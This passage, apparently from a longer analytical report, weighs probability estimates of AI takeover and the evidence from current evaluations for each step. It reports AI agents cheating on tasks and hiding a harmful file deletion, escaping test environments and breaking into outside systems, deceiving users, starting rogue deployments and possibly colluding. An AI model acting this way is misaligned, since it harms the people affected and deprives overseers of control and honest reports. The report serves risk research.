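| Alignment difficulty: AIs that will not seek power in practice are much harder to make than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 31% |
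| Serious failures: some AIs in use seek power and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 15% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 31% |
| Catastrophe: the loss destroys most of the value that humanity's future could have had | 95% | 2% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit every premise, such as one caused by an AI somebody built out of scientific curiosity.

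The last column is a calculation from his figures, and not his own. It uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

share of a premise = ln(its probability) / ln(product of all six)

A premise that is certain has no share of the improbability, and a premise with a 25% chance has twice the share of one with a 50% chance. The shares add up to 100%, apart from rounding. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment together account for about 62% of the improbability, while building and incentives together account for 22%.

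Carlsmith gives alignment difficulty only 40%, partly because practical alignment would be enough. He also expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before anyone uses the AI, unless the AI hides them. On disempowerment, he notes that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, far short of humanity losing control of its future. But he doesn't put the chance much lower, because a world that had already let AIs do that much harm would be in serious trouble.

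He considers all these numbers uncertain. When he put low and high estimates into the same calculation, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the separate premises, but he must have raised more than his estimates that people would be able to build these AIs and have incentives to do so, because certainty about both would have brought the original total to only 9.9%.

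### Is building the AI the hard part?

That calculation is also a simple test of whether the estimate depends mainly on capability. If people are sure to build these AIs and to have strong reasons for it, the estimate roughly doubles, from 5.1% to 9.9%. Certainty about either disempowerment or alignment difficulty alone would raise it from 5.1% to 12.8%. On Carlsmith's figures, most of the doubt remains after someone has built a capable AI.

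The test doesn't refute Yudkowsky's version of the claim, because he has in mind a much more capable AI than Carlsmith's building premise requires. If an AI like that sought power, disempowerment would be close to certain. Treating disempowerment as certain, along with building and incentives, brings the total probability to about 25%, and alignment difficulty then accounts for about two-thirds of the remaining improbability. So capability could still be the main factor in whether an AI would win, but it matters much less to whether the AI would try.

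The estimates don't show how hard the decisive step is. Carlsmith's disempowerment premise covers most of the later steps, including gaining resources, taking the decisive step and keeping control. Two people could both give it 40% but disagree about which step is hardest. One might expect the AI to run out of money and computers, while the other might expect it to get plenty of both and then fail to defeat an army.

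### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked outside experts to review the report and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith collected their responses in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Twelve reviewers' overall estimates are public, ranging from Thorstad's 0.00002% to Soares's more than 77%. Soares wrote in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that 5% was much too low.

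The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. They first answered alone, then challenged each other's reasoning on a shared platform and made final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The table compares their medians, in percent, with the answers of five reviewers: the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the philosopher David Wallace, an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and Thorstad.

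| | Building | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Serious failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | no answer | 2 |
| Software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
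| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Wallace and the software engineer both estimate 2%, for almost opposite reasons. Wallace doubts that people will build such AIs by 2070, and suspects that they would have to understand an AI's goals fairly well to build one at all. The engineer expects people to build them, but thinks early accidents will lead to repairs before anything does a trillion dollars of damage.

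Ten of the twelve reviewers gave a separate probability for each of the first five premises, and they disagreed about which premise was weakest. Three gave their lowest probability to alignment difficulty, two to building, two to serious failures, two to disempowerment, and one to incentives.

Among these ten, the estimates for alignment difficulty run from 0.1% to 80%, and those for disempowerment from 0.5% to 95%. Thorstad gave the lowest estimate for both. Without his estimates, the widest ranges are for building, from 10% to 90%, and serious failures, from 10% to 95%. Everyone except Thorstad put incentives between 50% and 90%, a much narrower range.

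The disagreement over disempowerment is largely about whether people could still recover after serious failures. Aschenbrenner thinks they could recover fairly easily using better security, control over computing power, and other AIs, unless AI improved extremely fast or many AIs kept up a coordinated deception for years. Soares thinks there is only a small gap in ability between an AI that can do great damage and one that nobody can stop. If he is right, people may get few serious failures to learn from before they lose control.

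The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that people would build these AIs and find them hard to align, but much less worried about what would follow. The disempowerment step accounts for nearly half of the improbability in their figures, while the building and incentives steps together account for about 5%. Multiplying their medians gives a 10% chance of a trillion dollars of damage but a 0.5% chance of disempowerment. Carlsmith's figures imply about a 5.4% chance of disempowerment, roughly ten times as high.

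Their 40% for catastrophe means they doubted that permanent disempowerment would ruin humanity's future. Carlsmith considers this mostly an ethical question, on which a good forecasting record is little help. The answer also doesn't affect how likely a takeover is.

Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' view. He had already assumed that many thoughtful people would be less worried than he was, and their written arguments did little to persuade him. He also isn't sure how far their forecasting records, which come mostly from shorter-term questions, apply to events decades away. The superforecasters were more worried about the long run, and gave a 6% chance that AI out of human control will cause an existential catastrophe by 2200 if people develop AI with roughly human-level general ability by 2070.

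### Ways the chain could break

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the question from the other side and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four possibilities:

- **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard, so AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful.
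- **Alignment:** AI becomes that powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Each possibility is a layer of safety, and humanity is lost only if all four fail. The chance of destruction is therefore the product of the four chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed. Cappelen and colleagues work through several sets of attitudes:

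| | Technical plateau works | Cultural plateau works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

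The pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates of the chance that each layer fails differ by a factor of only nine. Moderate disagreements about each layer can therefore produce a very large disagreement about the overall probability.

The three philosophers think the strong optimist is too confident, because each layer has its own problems. Companies are putting enormous amounts of money and talent into overcoming technical barriers. A lasting ban would need agreement among rivals who each stand to gain from breaking it. AIs may compete with people for scarce resources, or resist human control. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time. If it had an independent 0.1% chance of failing each year, humanity would have only about a 5% chance of surviving 3,000 years.

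They argue more broadly that optimists also owe an explanation. Someone who is 80% sure that one of the plateaus will hold must also be at least 75% sure of alignment or oversight to keep the chance of destruction at 5% or below. This demand is fair, but it is more severe than it looks because the philosophers are considering the next few thousand years. For the same reason, their totals shouldn't be compared with Carlsmith's estimate for 2070.

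Their definition of destruction also differs from takeover. It includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of meaningful choice over one's own life. It excludes a future in which AIs hold political power but let people live much as they like, which most writers would call a takeover.

None of the four layers covers the case where an AI tries to destroy humanity but lacks the ability. *AI Survival Stories* defines "extremely powerful" AIs as those with whatever abilities the task requires, so the difficulty of the final step is hidden in a definition, as it is in Dung's argument. A critic who thinks execution will always be too hard would have to assign a high probability to a technical plateau, even if they expected AI to become far more intelligent than people.

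### Why forecasters disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to find out whether people disagree about AI risk simply because they haven't understood each other. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

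Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well by the end, but their estimates had hardly changed. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Both groups thought powerful AI would probably be built. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond people in every relevant field, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

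The two groups still disagree about capability, but at a higher level. The institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world and hold at least as much power relative to people as people have relative to other species. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought physical abilities would matter as well as mental ones, or that many uncommon tasks would still need people.

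The two groups' estimates were much closer over a thousand years. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. Much of their disagreement about this century is therefore about how soon such outcomes might happen.

Few events before 2030 looked likely to settle the disagreement. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants' figures implied that the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points. The sceptics mainly wanted to see demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, while the worried group cared more about progress in alignment research.

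The study can't measure expert opinion in general, because the institute chose two camps that strongly disagreed. The study also counted only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years as an existential catastrophe. A takeover that left people alive and reasonably prosperous would not count, so a sceptic with a very low estimate could still think a takeover was fairly likely.

### Objections to multiplying the stages

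Which stage looks hardest depends partly on where the author divides the argument. If Carlsmith had split disempowerment into four steps with an 80% chance each, none of them would look difficult, but the total would hardly change, since the four together have a 41% chance. If he had instead merged serious failures, disempowerment and catastrophe into one premise, it would have a 25% chance and be the least likely in the argument.

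Comparing larger groups of premises partly solves this problem. Logarithmic shares add up, so splitting a stage more finely doesn't change its total share if the estimates are consistent. In Carlsmith's six-premise version, the premises after alignment difficulty account for about 47% of the improbability. In his three-premise version, where he gave the stages 65%, 35% and 20%, the corresponding share is 52%. The two shares are fairly close, but that may be because he remembered his first estimates.

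Forecasters can also underestimate the total probability by treating related stages as independent. Imagine that the world is equally likely to be careful or careless. In a careful world, each of five stages has a 20% chance of going the AI's way, and in a careless world each has an 80% chance. Someone who doesn't know which world they are in would give the first stage 50%. If they also give every later stage 50%, they get a total of about 3%, but the correct total is about 16%. Once the first stage has gone the AI's way, the world is probably careless, so the chance for the second stage should rise to 68%.

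The overall estimate also falls when people are reluctant to call any condition nearly certain. A commenter on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* points out that anyone can make up extra conditions, such as the universe not having been destroyed by a freak physics event. Ten such conditions, each given a cautious 99%, would cut the estimate by about a tenth, even though none of them concerns AI.

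Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. Garfinkel's six figures multiply to 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have guessed a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but their overall figure was 1%. Part of that gap may come from multiplying medians, since the median answers to different questions need not come from the same person.

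The direct estimates aren't necessarily better. Carlsmith replies that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is more accurate, and that some events do require many things to happen. He also worries about influences in the other direction, since very specific visions of the future are usually wrong and most of the people he discusses AI with are unusually worried about it.

A low probability can still be a strong claim. A reader of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained that its 5% estimate amounts to 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070. Soares thinks the conjunctive argument should be the one for survival, because people would have to get many things right. Listing those things and multiplying their probabilities would make survival look unlikely, for the same reason that Carlsmith's list makes catastrophe look unlikely. Forecasters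 can check their estimates by trying both lists, since two answers that add up to much less than 100% reveal a mistake.

Some critics doubt that single probabilities should be used. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6, and choosing one number in between would hide how little anyone knows about the die. The same approach would give each stage of a takeover a range of probabilities. Someone who put alignment difficulty between 15% and 80% and disempowerment between 20% and 95% could not say which step was harder for the AI without better evidence about at least one of them.

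## What tests of current AI systems show about each step

Tests of AI systems can replace some of this guesswork. Nobody has tested a whole takeover, but researchers have measured some of the abilities it would require. They have also recorded what AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, do when cheating or breaking into a system would help them. The evidence is strongest for the first step, building a capable AI, and gets weaker towards the last.

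### Why METR considers the risk low

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment in its Claude models was low. One of the argument's eight claims is about ability, namely that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". Most of the others are about motives, for example that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, or about safeguards that would probably prevent a catastrophe even if the models were misaligned.

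METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, as their best guess, but did not accept most of its reasons. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they based their guess mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

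This supports the view that capability is the binding constraint for now, meaning the one that would change the outcome if it were loosened. If the reviewers are right, weaker safeguards would have added little to the risk from these models, while greater ability could have added a lot.

The review provides much less evidence about the other links, because a model that isn't capable enough to take over doesn't test them. Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training might be good enough for a more capable model, but METR's agreement is no evidence that they are. It also doesn't show that a much more capable model would succeed at a takeover, because execution could still be hard.

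The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by two earlier models as "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and its rating has since become slightly less reassuring.

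### How quickly the models are improving

If limited ability keeps the risk low, it matters how long the limits will last. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week METR study, carried out between August and October 2026, of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The METR team examined the performance of released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively credited about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

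The estimate is uncertain. Different analyses of the benchmarks give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

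Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, thinks a doubling is a bigger change than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that AI improves for two reasons: developers use more computing power, and researchers find better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to account for the whole speed-up. Let *s* be the old rate of improvement from methods, *s*′ the new rate, and *c* the unchanged contribution of computing power. A doubling of the total then means

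*s*′ + *c* = 2(*s* + *c*), so *s*′ / *s* = 2 + *c* / *s*

If computing power used to contribute 50% to 100% as much as methods did, methods must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra gives the same estimate but widens it to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

Researchers also need computers for their experiments, so progress speeds up less than their labour does. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally. The speed-up in labour then has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, so methods that improve 2 to 3 times as fast require labour that is 4 to 9 times as fast. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she suggests the labour figure may now be about 10 times. Anthropic employees have informally reported about 12 times.

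Those two figures agree strikingly well, but the calculation magnifies any error in the total speed-up it starts from. Under the same assumptions, and before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, a total speed-up of 1.1 times requires labour to be only about 1.3 or 1.4 times as productive, while a speed-up of 2.9 times requires roughly 15 to 23 times. METR's range is therefore consistent with anything from a useful set of tools to a transformation of the whole research process.

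Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). He notes that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns to stop further acceleration, although Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Even without compounding, a doubled pace matters a good deal, because a company that had expected to need four years to make its safeguards ready for a certain level of ability would now have two.

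Most of the measured progress is on tasks with clear answers, a category that includes AI's recent mathematical proofs. Nobody knows how far it carries over to messier work such as deceiving an investigator or running a secret business, but it bears directly on the first step. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" another of its thresholds, for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Cotra thinks, based on METR's findings, that the company has probably crossed it already.

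### Long projects and planning

A takeover would probably involve months or years of work, much of it without clear feedback. METR usually measures sustained work by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI completes about half the time. In METR's original work on software, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. METR later examined nine benchmarks in areas such as science, mathematics, robotics and self-driving, and found generally similar rates of improvement.

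If an AI can do tasks that take a person one eight-hour day, its time horizon would have to double about eight times to reach tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours. That would take a little over four and a half years at the original rate, or less than two and a half years if the horizon doubled twice as fast. These are only extrapolations, and an AI that succeeds half the time would be unlikely to carry out a conspiracy successfully.

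Direct tests still show weaknesses in long, open-ended work. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) gave it 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model had managed in METR's tests, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to aim for and which information to put first. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

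Poor judgement about what matters would be a serious handicap in a takeover, where nobody provides a list of subgoals. But in the same test, METR couldn't establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do, because it had too few hard tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure. A safety case that relies on models' limited abilities becomes weaker when testers run out of tasks that the models fail.

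### Cheating and other evidence about motives

The second and third links are about what goals an AI has and whether it acts on those goals. Researchers can't observe an AI's goals directly, so most of the evidence is about its behavior. One common measure is reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the job properly.

The security start-up Gray Swan began publishing such results in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models on this test, and the company keeps the tasks private so that they stay out of training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios set in 11 simulated workplaces, and that each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was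 still using, and finished without reporting this.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating rates differ by a factor of almost 80 between the best and worst models, and by a factor of almost eight between Google's two models, so frequent cheating isn't an unavoidable result of building capable agents. That is encouraging for efforts to make AIs trustworthy, but low rates still add up. In a million runs on similar tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about 8,000 times.

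Deleting a colleague's file also doesn't show that an agent wants to run the world. An agent may cheat because training rewarded finished tasks, and care about nothing beyond the task in hand. The results show that agents sometimes do what their users clearly wouldn't want, which is a mild form of the second link. They provide little evidence about ambition, or about what an agent would do with a real chance of gaining power.

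There is some evidence that cheating can lead to worse behavior. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, describes Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways. It also describes a July incident in which a group of OpenAI agents, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

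The Hugging Face break-in resembles the hide-and-seek experiment that Carlsmith used to illustrate instrumental convergence. The agents in the break-in had a narrow aim, and gaining access to somebody else's computers happened to serve it, so they didn't need to want power for its own sake. The break-in is stronger evidence than the game because the computers were real and their owner hadn't agreed to take part.

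Measured cheating rates depend heavily on the test. For *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode had 22 models attempt 23 hacking puzzles under three sets of instructions, and his team checked all 1,518 attempts. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the successes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. An earlier study had found only 3.4%. Telling the models not to cheat and warning them of the consequences reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but a stricter instruction led four of the models to cheat more.

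The same study shows that cheating can distort measurements of ability. The models passed 41.5% of the puzzles on average, but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A tester who looked only at passes would have overestimated their skill at the intended task. But some models cheated by finding answers in the computer system that ran the test, which itself takes some hacking skill.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found similar behaviour. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute used an AI monitor to search the records of cybersecurity tests for actions that broke the rules. It treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes one model that raised concerns about a forbidden action and then took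 it anyway, and another that recognised the rules but treated its own exceptions as acceptable. The institute warns that more capable models could do more harm when they cheat, even if they don't cheat more often.

### Gaining access and resources

Tests of the fifth link measure whether an AI could get hold of computers, money and copies of itself. RepliBench, which AISI built in 2025, is one of the more thorough sets. It divides self-replication into obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's own files, installing them on other computers and keeping the copies running. Given ten attempts at each task, the best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but on only nine groups in their hardest versions. Models could rent computers, for instance, but had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running reliably.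 AISI concluded that the models didn't yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

Those models are now far out of date, so the results are better read as a minimum for current models. A real copy would also need to succeed at every group of tasks to survive, so a score of 15 out of 20 doesn't mean a model is three-quarters of the way to escaping. More recent work tests inclination as well as ability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes tests that put leading models in escape scenarios to see whether they spread to more resources or act to ensure their own survival.

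Several incidents provide less controlled but more realistic evidence about access. In one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally limit hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the long-run rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%.

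In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records, and later found the fourth in a set that this search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. Four in 481 million would be a misleading rate, because most of the models in those records probably had no internet access.

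People disagree about what such incidents reveal. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a critic who complains that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best understood as the result of a faulty set-up, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from this claim. A model that sincerely believes it is in a simulation may not intend to harm anyone. But a faulty set-up can't explain the AISI runs, where the internet access was deliberate. For the fifth link, the model's beliefs matter less than its ability to get into real systems.

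The best evidence about where the models still fall short comes from a METR project in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR studied the agents they were using internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the project as a pilot assessment of "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run by themselves without people's knowledge. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.

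METR judges that keeping a rogue deployment running against a determined effort to shut it down was well beyond the abilities it had observed. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases of agents overstepping their instructions. In 25 of these cases the agent also deceived people, and in five it took steps that might have fooled a user who looked more closely. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its records.

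METR's result is some of the most useful evidence on whether the later steps are harder than the earlier ones. The agents of early 2026 could plausibly have started acting outside human control, but they could not plausibly have stayed outside it. Both are abilities, so a supporter of the capability argument could reply that a better model would manage to stay outside control as well. A critic could reply that surviving a shutdown also depends on who owns the computers and the electricity supply. The result fits both views, and it doesn't show whether an AI could take control of anything larger than some computers.

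### Persuasion

An AI without a body can get things done by persuading people, which might help it gain resources, avoid being stopped or take the decisive step. One of the largest studies of AI persuasion is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, several of them at AISI. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part, and most of them discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers compared how far people's opinions moved.

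Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more so. Using a larger model or tailoring arguments to each person had less effect. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

These findings weaken the idea that persuasive power simply grows with general capability, because developers can raise or lower it considerably in models of the same size. The models tested were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the study can't show how persuasive AI systems could become.

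Changing someone's opinion on a tax is very different from recruiting an accomplice. The participants risked nothing by agreeing, and nobody asked them to break the law or betray their employer. But an average effect can hide the few people who would be easiest to recruit. Researchers can't test recruitment fully because it would be unethical to try to talk volunteers into real crimes.

### Can separate abilities be added up?

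TakeOverBench, a website by the Existential Risk Observatory and the campaign group Pause AI, tries to assemble results like these into a picture of takeover risk. It starts from nine dangerous capabilities that Toby Shevlane and colleagues listed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023):

- hacking
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- acquiring weapons
- long-term planning
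- developing AI
- awareness of its own situation
- spreading copies of itself

The site's makers reviewed dozens of public benchmarks, chose the ones they considered most rigorous and relevant, and matched them to these capabilities. They explain why they chose each benchmark and what its limitations are. They then wrote several takeover scenarios and linked each to the capabilities it would require. The site also shows how many months ago each benchmark was last updated, because old results can make current AI look weaker than it is.

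Matching each step to tests of current systems helps find gaps in the evidence. If a scenario depends on political strategy and the only relevant benchmark is a year out of date, a reader can see that nobody knows how close the scenario is. The matching also makes defenders of takeover arguments state which abilities their scenarios need, as critics have often asked them to do.

A total score would be much harder to interpret. Suppose a scenario requires all nine capabilities, and an AI scores 90% on eight of them and zero on the ninth. Its average is 80%, but it can't carry out the scenario. Using the lowest score would be too strict, because one ability can sometimes make up for another. An AI that is bad at hacking might be good enough at persuasion to get a password from an employee. A benchmark score also isn't a probability of success in the world, so an AI that solves 90% of a set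 of hacking puzzles doesn't have a 90% chance of getting into a well-defended military network.

An AI that is good at hacking and persuasion may still be unable to combine them in a takeover. It would have to decide when to use each, keep its stories consistent, and notice when a plan was failing. METR saw poor priorities in Mythos 5, a weakness of this kind that separate tests of hacking and persuasion would not detect.

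In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI, chose not to say how abilities would combine or what levels of them would be dangerous, because they think people don't yet understand this well enough. They concentrate instead on the setting where people put an AI to work, the means they give it of affecting the world, and what they permit it to do. The same model is far more dangerous if it can operate a power grid than if it can only read the grid's maintenance records.

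The term "state of vulnerability" describes a world in which AIs have, or could get, enough resources, access, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. That trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. On this account, capability benchmarks measure only one of the necessary conditions. The others depend largely on decisions by companies and governments, which can change quickly without any model becoming more intelligent.

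Shevlane's nine capabilities don't include running power stations or chip factories without people, which an AI would need to do to keep control for good. An AI could therefore score 100% on all nine and still depend on human workers. If people had already handed those industries over to it, it might need far less than 100% to keep control.

### Why nobody can test the decisive step

Three of the seven links have no direct test. Researchers can observe whether an AI takes a staged opportunity to misbehave, but not whether it would choose to take over if it really could. They also can't observe the decisive step itself or whether an AI could keep control afterwards.

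As with the first critical try, a realistic test of the decisive step would have to give an AI a real chance of seizing power. Researchers could use a simulation instead, but they would have to decide how simulated governments, armies and workers respond, which is a large part of what defenders and critics disagree about. The AI's success would then depend on whether the designers assume that officials panic and power companies surrender, or that everybody cooperates against it.

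The AI might also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its assessment, since its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model planning a treacherous turn would deliberately fail to take over in a test. Just as a kind person can be ruthless in a board game, a model that didn't want power might take over in an obvious simulation just to play along.

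Even a genuine failure would show only that one model, with certain tools, couldn't defeat certain defences. The result might not hold for the next model, or for the same model after companies put it in charge of more factories.

Researchers can more easily test how people would resist a takeover. A company could rehearse shutting down all copies of a model at once and time the process. Governments could check whether power stations would keep running if their software suddenly became untrustworthy. These exercises would replace some assumptions about human resistance with measurements, though they wouldn't show what a superintelligence could do.

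## Takeover by many systems, or with no decisive step

Several AIs could take over together even if none could do so alone, and people could lose control even if no AI seized it. A developer that showed none of its models could take over by itself would not have ruled out either possibility.

Carlsmith describes three kinds of decisive strategic advantage that a group of AIs could have, in addition to the unilateral kind, in which one AI could take over alone.

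### AIs that cooperate

A group of AI systems has a coordination advantage if its members are able to work together and could take over by doing so. Humans lose control if all the members choose to take over together.

Carlsmith thinks this is harder to prevent than a unilateral advantage, because the likely defence against one powerful AI is other powerful AIs. A bank may need one to keep out an AI hacker. A company may need one to check work that its staff can't follow, and a country facing an AI-run army may want one of its own. Each AI would then be too weak to defeat all the others, but together they might be strong enough to defeat humanity.

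People could reduce this danger by depending less on AI agents for protection and giving some of that work to AI tools that make no plans of their own, or to ordinary software that experts can check. They could also stop AIs from coordinating, for example by denying them private channels. Carlsmith considers this an important safeguard while AIs are only somewhat better than people, but doubts it would hold for superintelligences doing things nobody can understand.

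Some groups of people may already have a similar advantage within their own countries, and Carlsmith asks how much our comfort with this depends on their motives. An army could usually overthrow its government if all the soldiers agreed. Most soldiers don't want to, and anyone who does risks being reported when they try to recruit others. Developers could try to create the same risk for AIs by rewarding any AI that exposed a plot.

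### AIs that act separately

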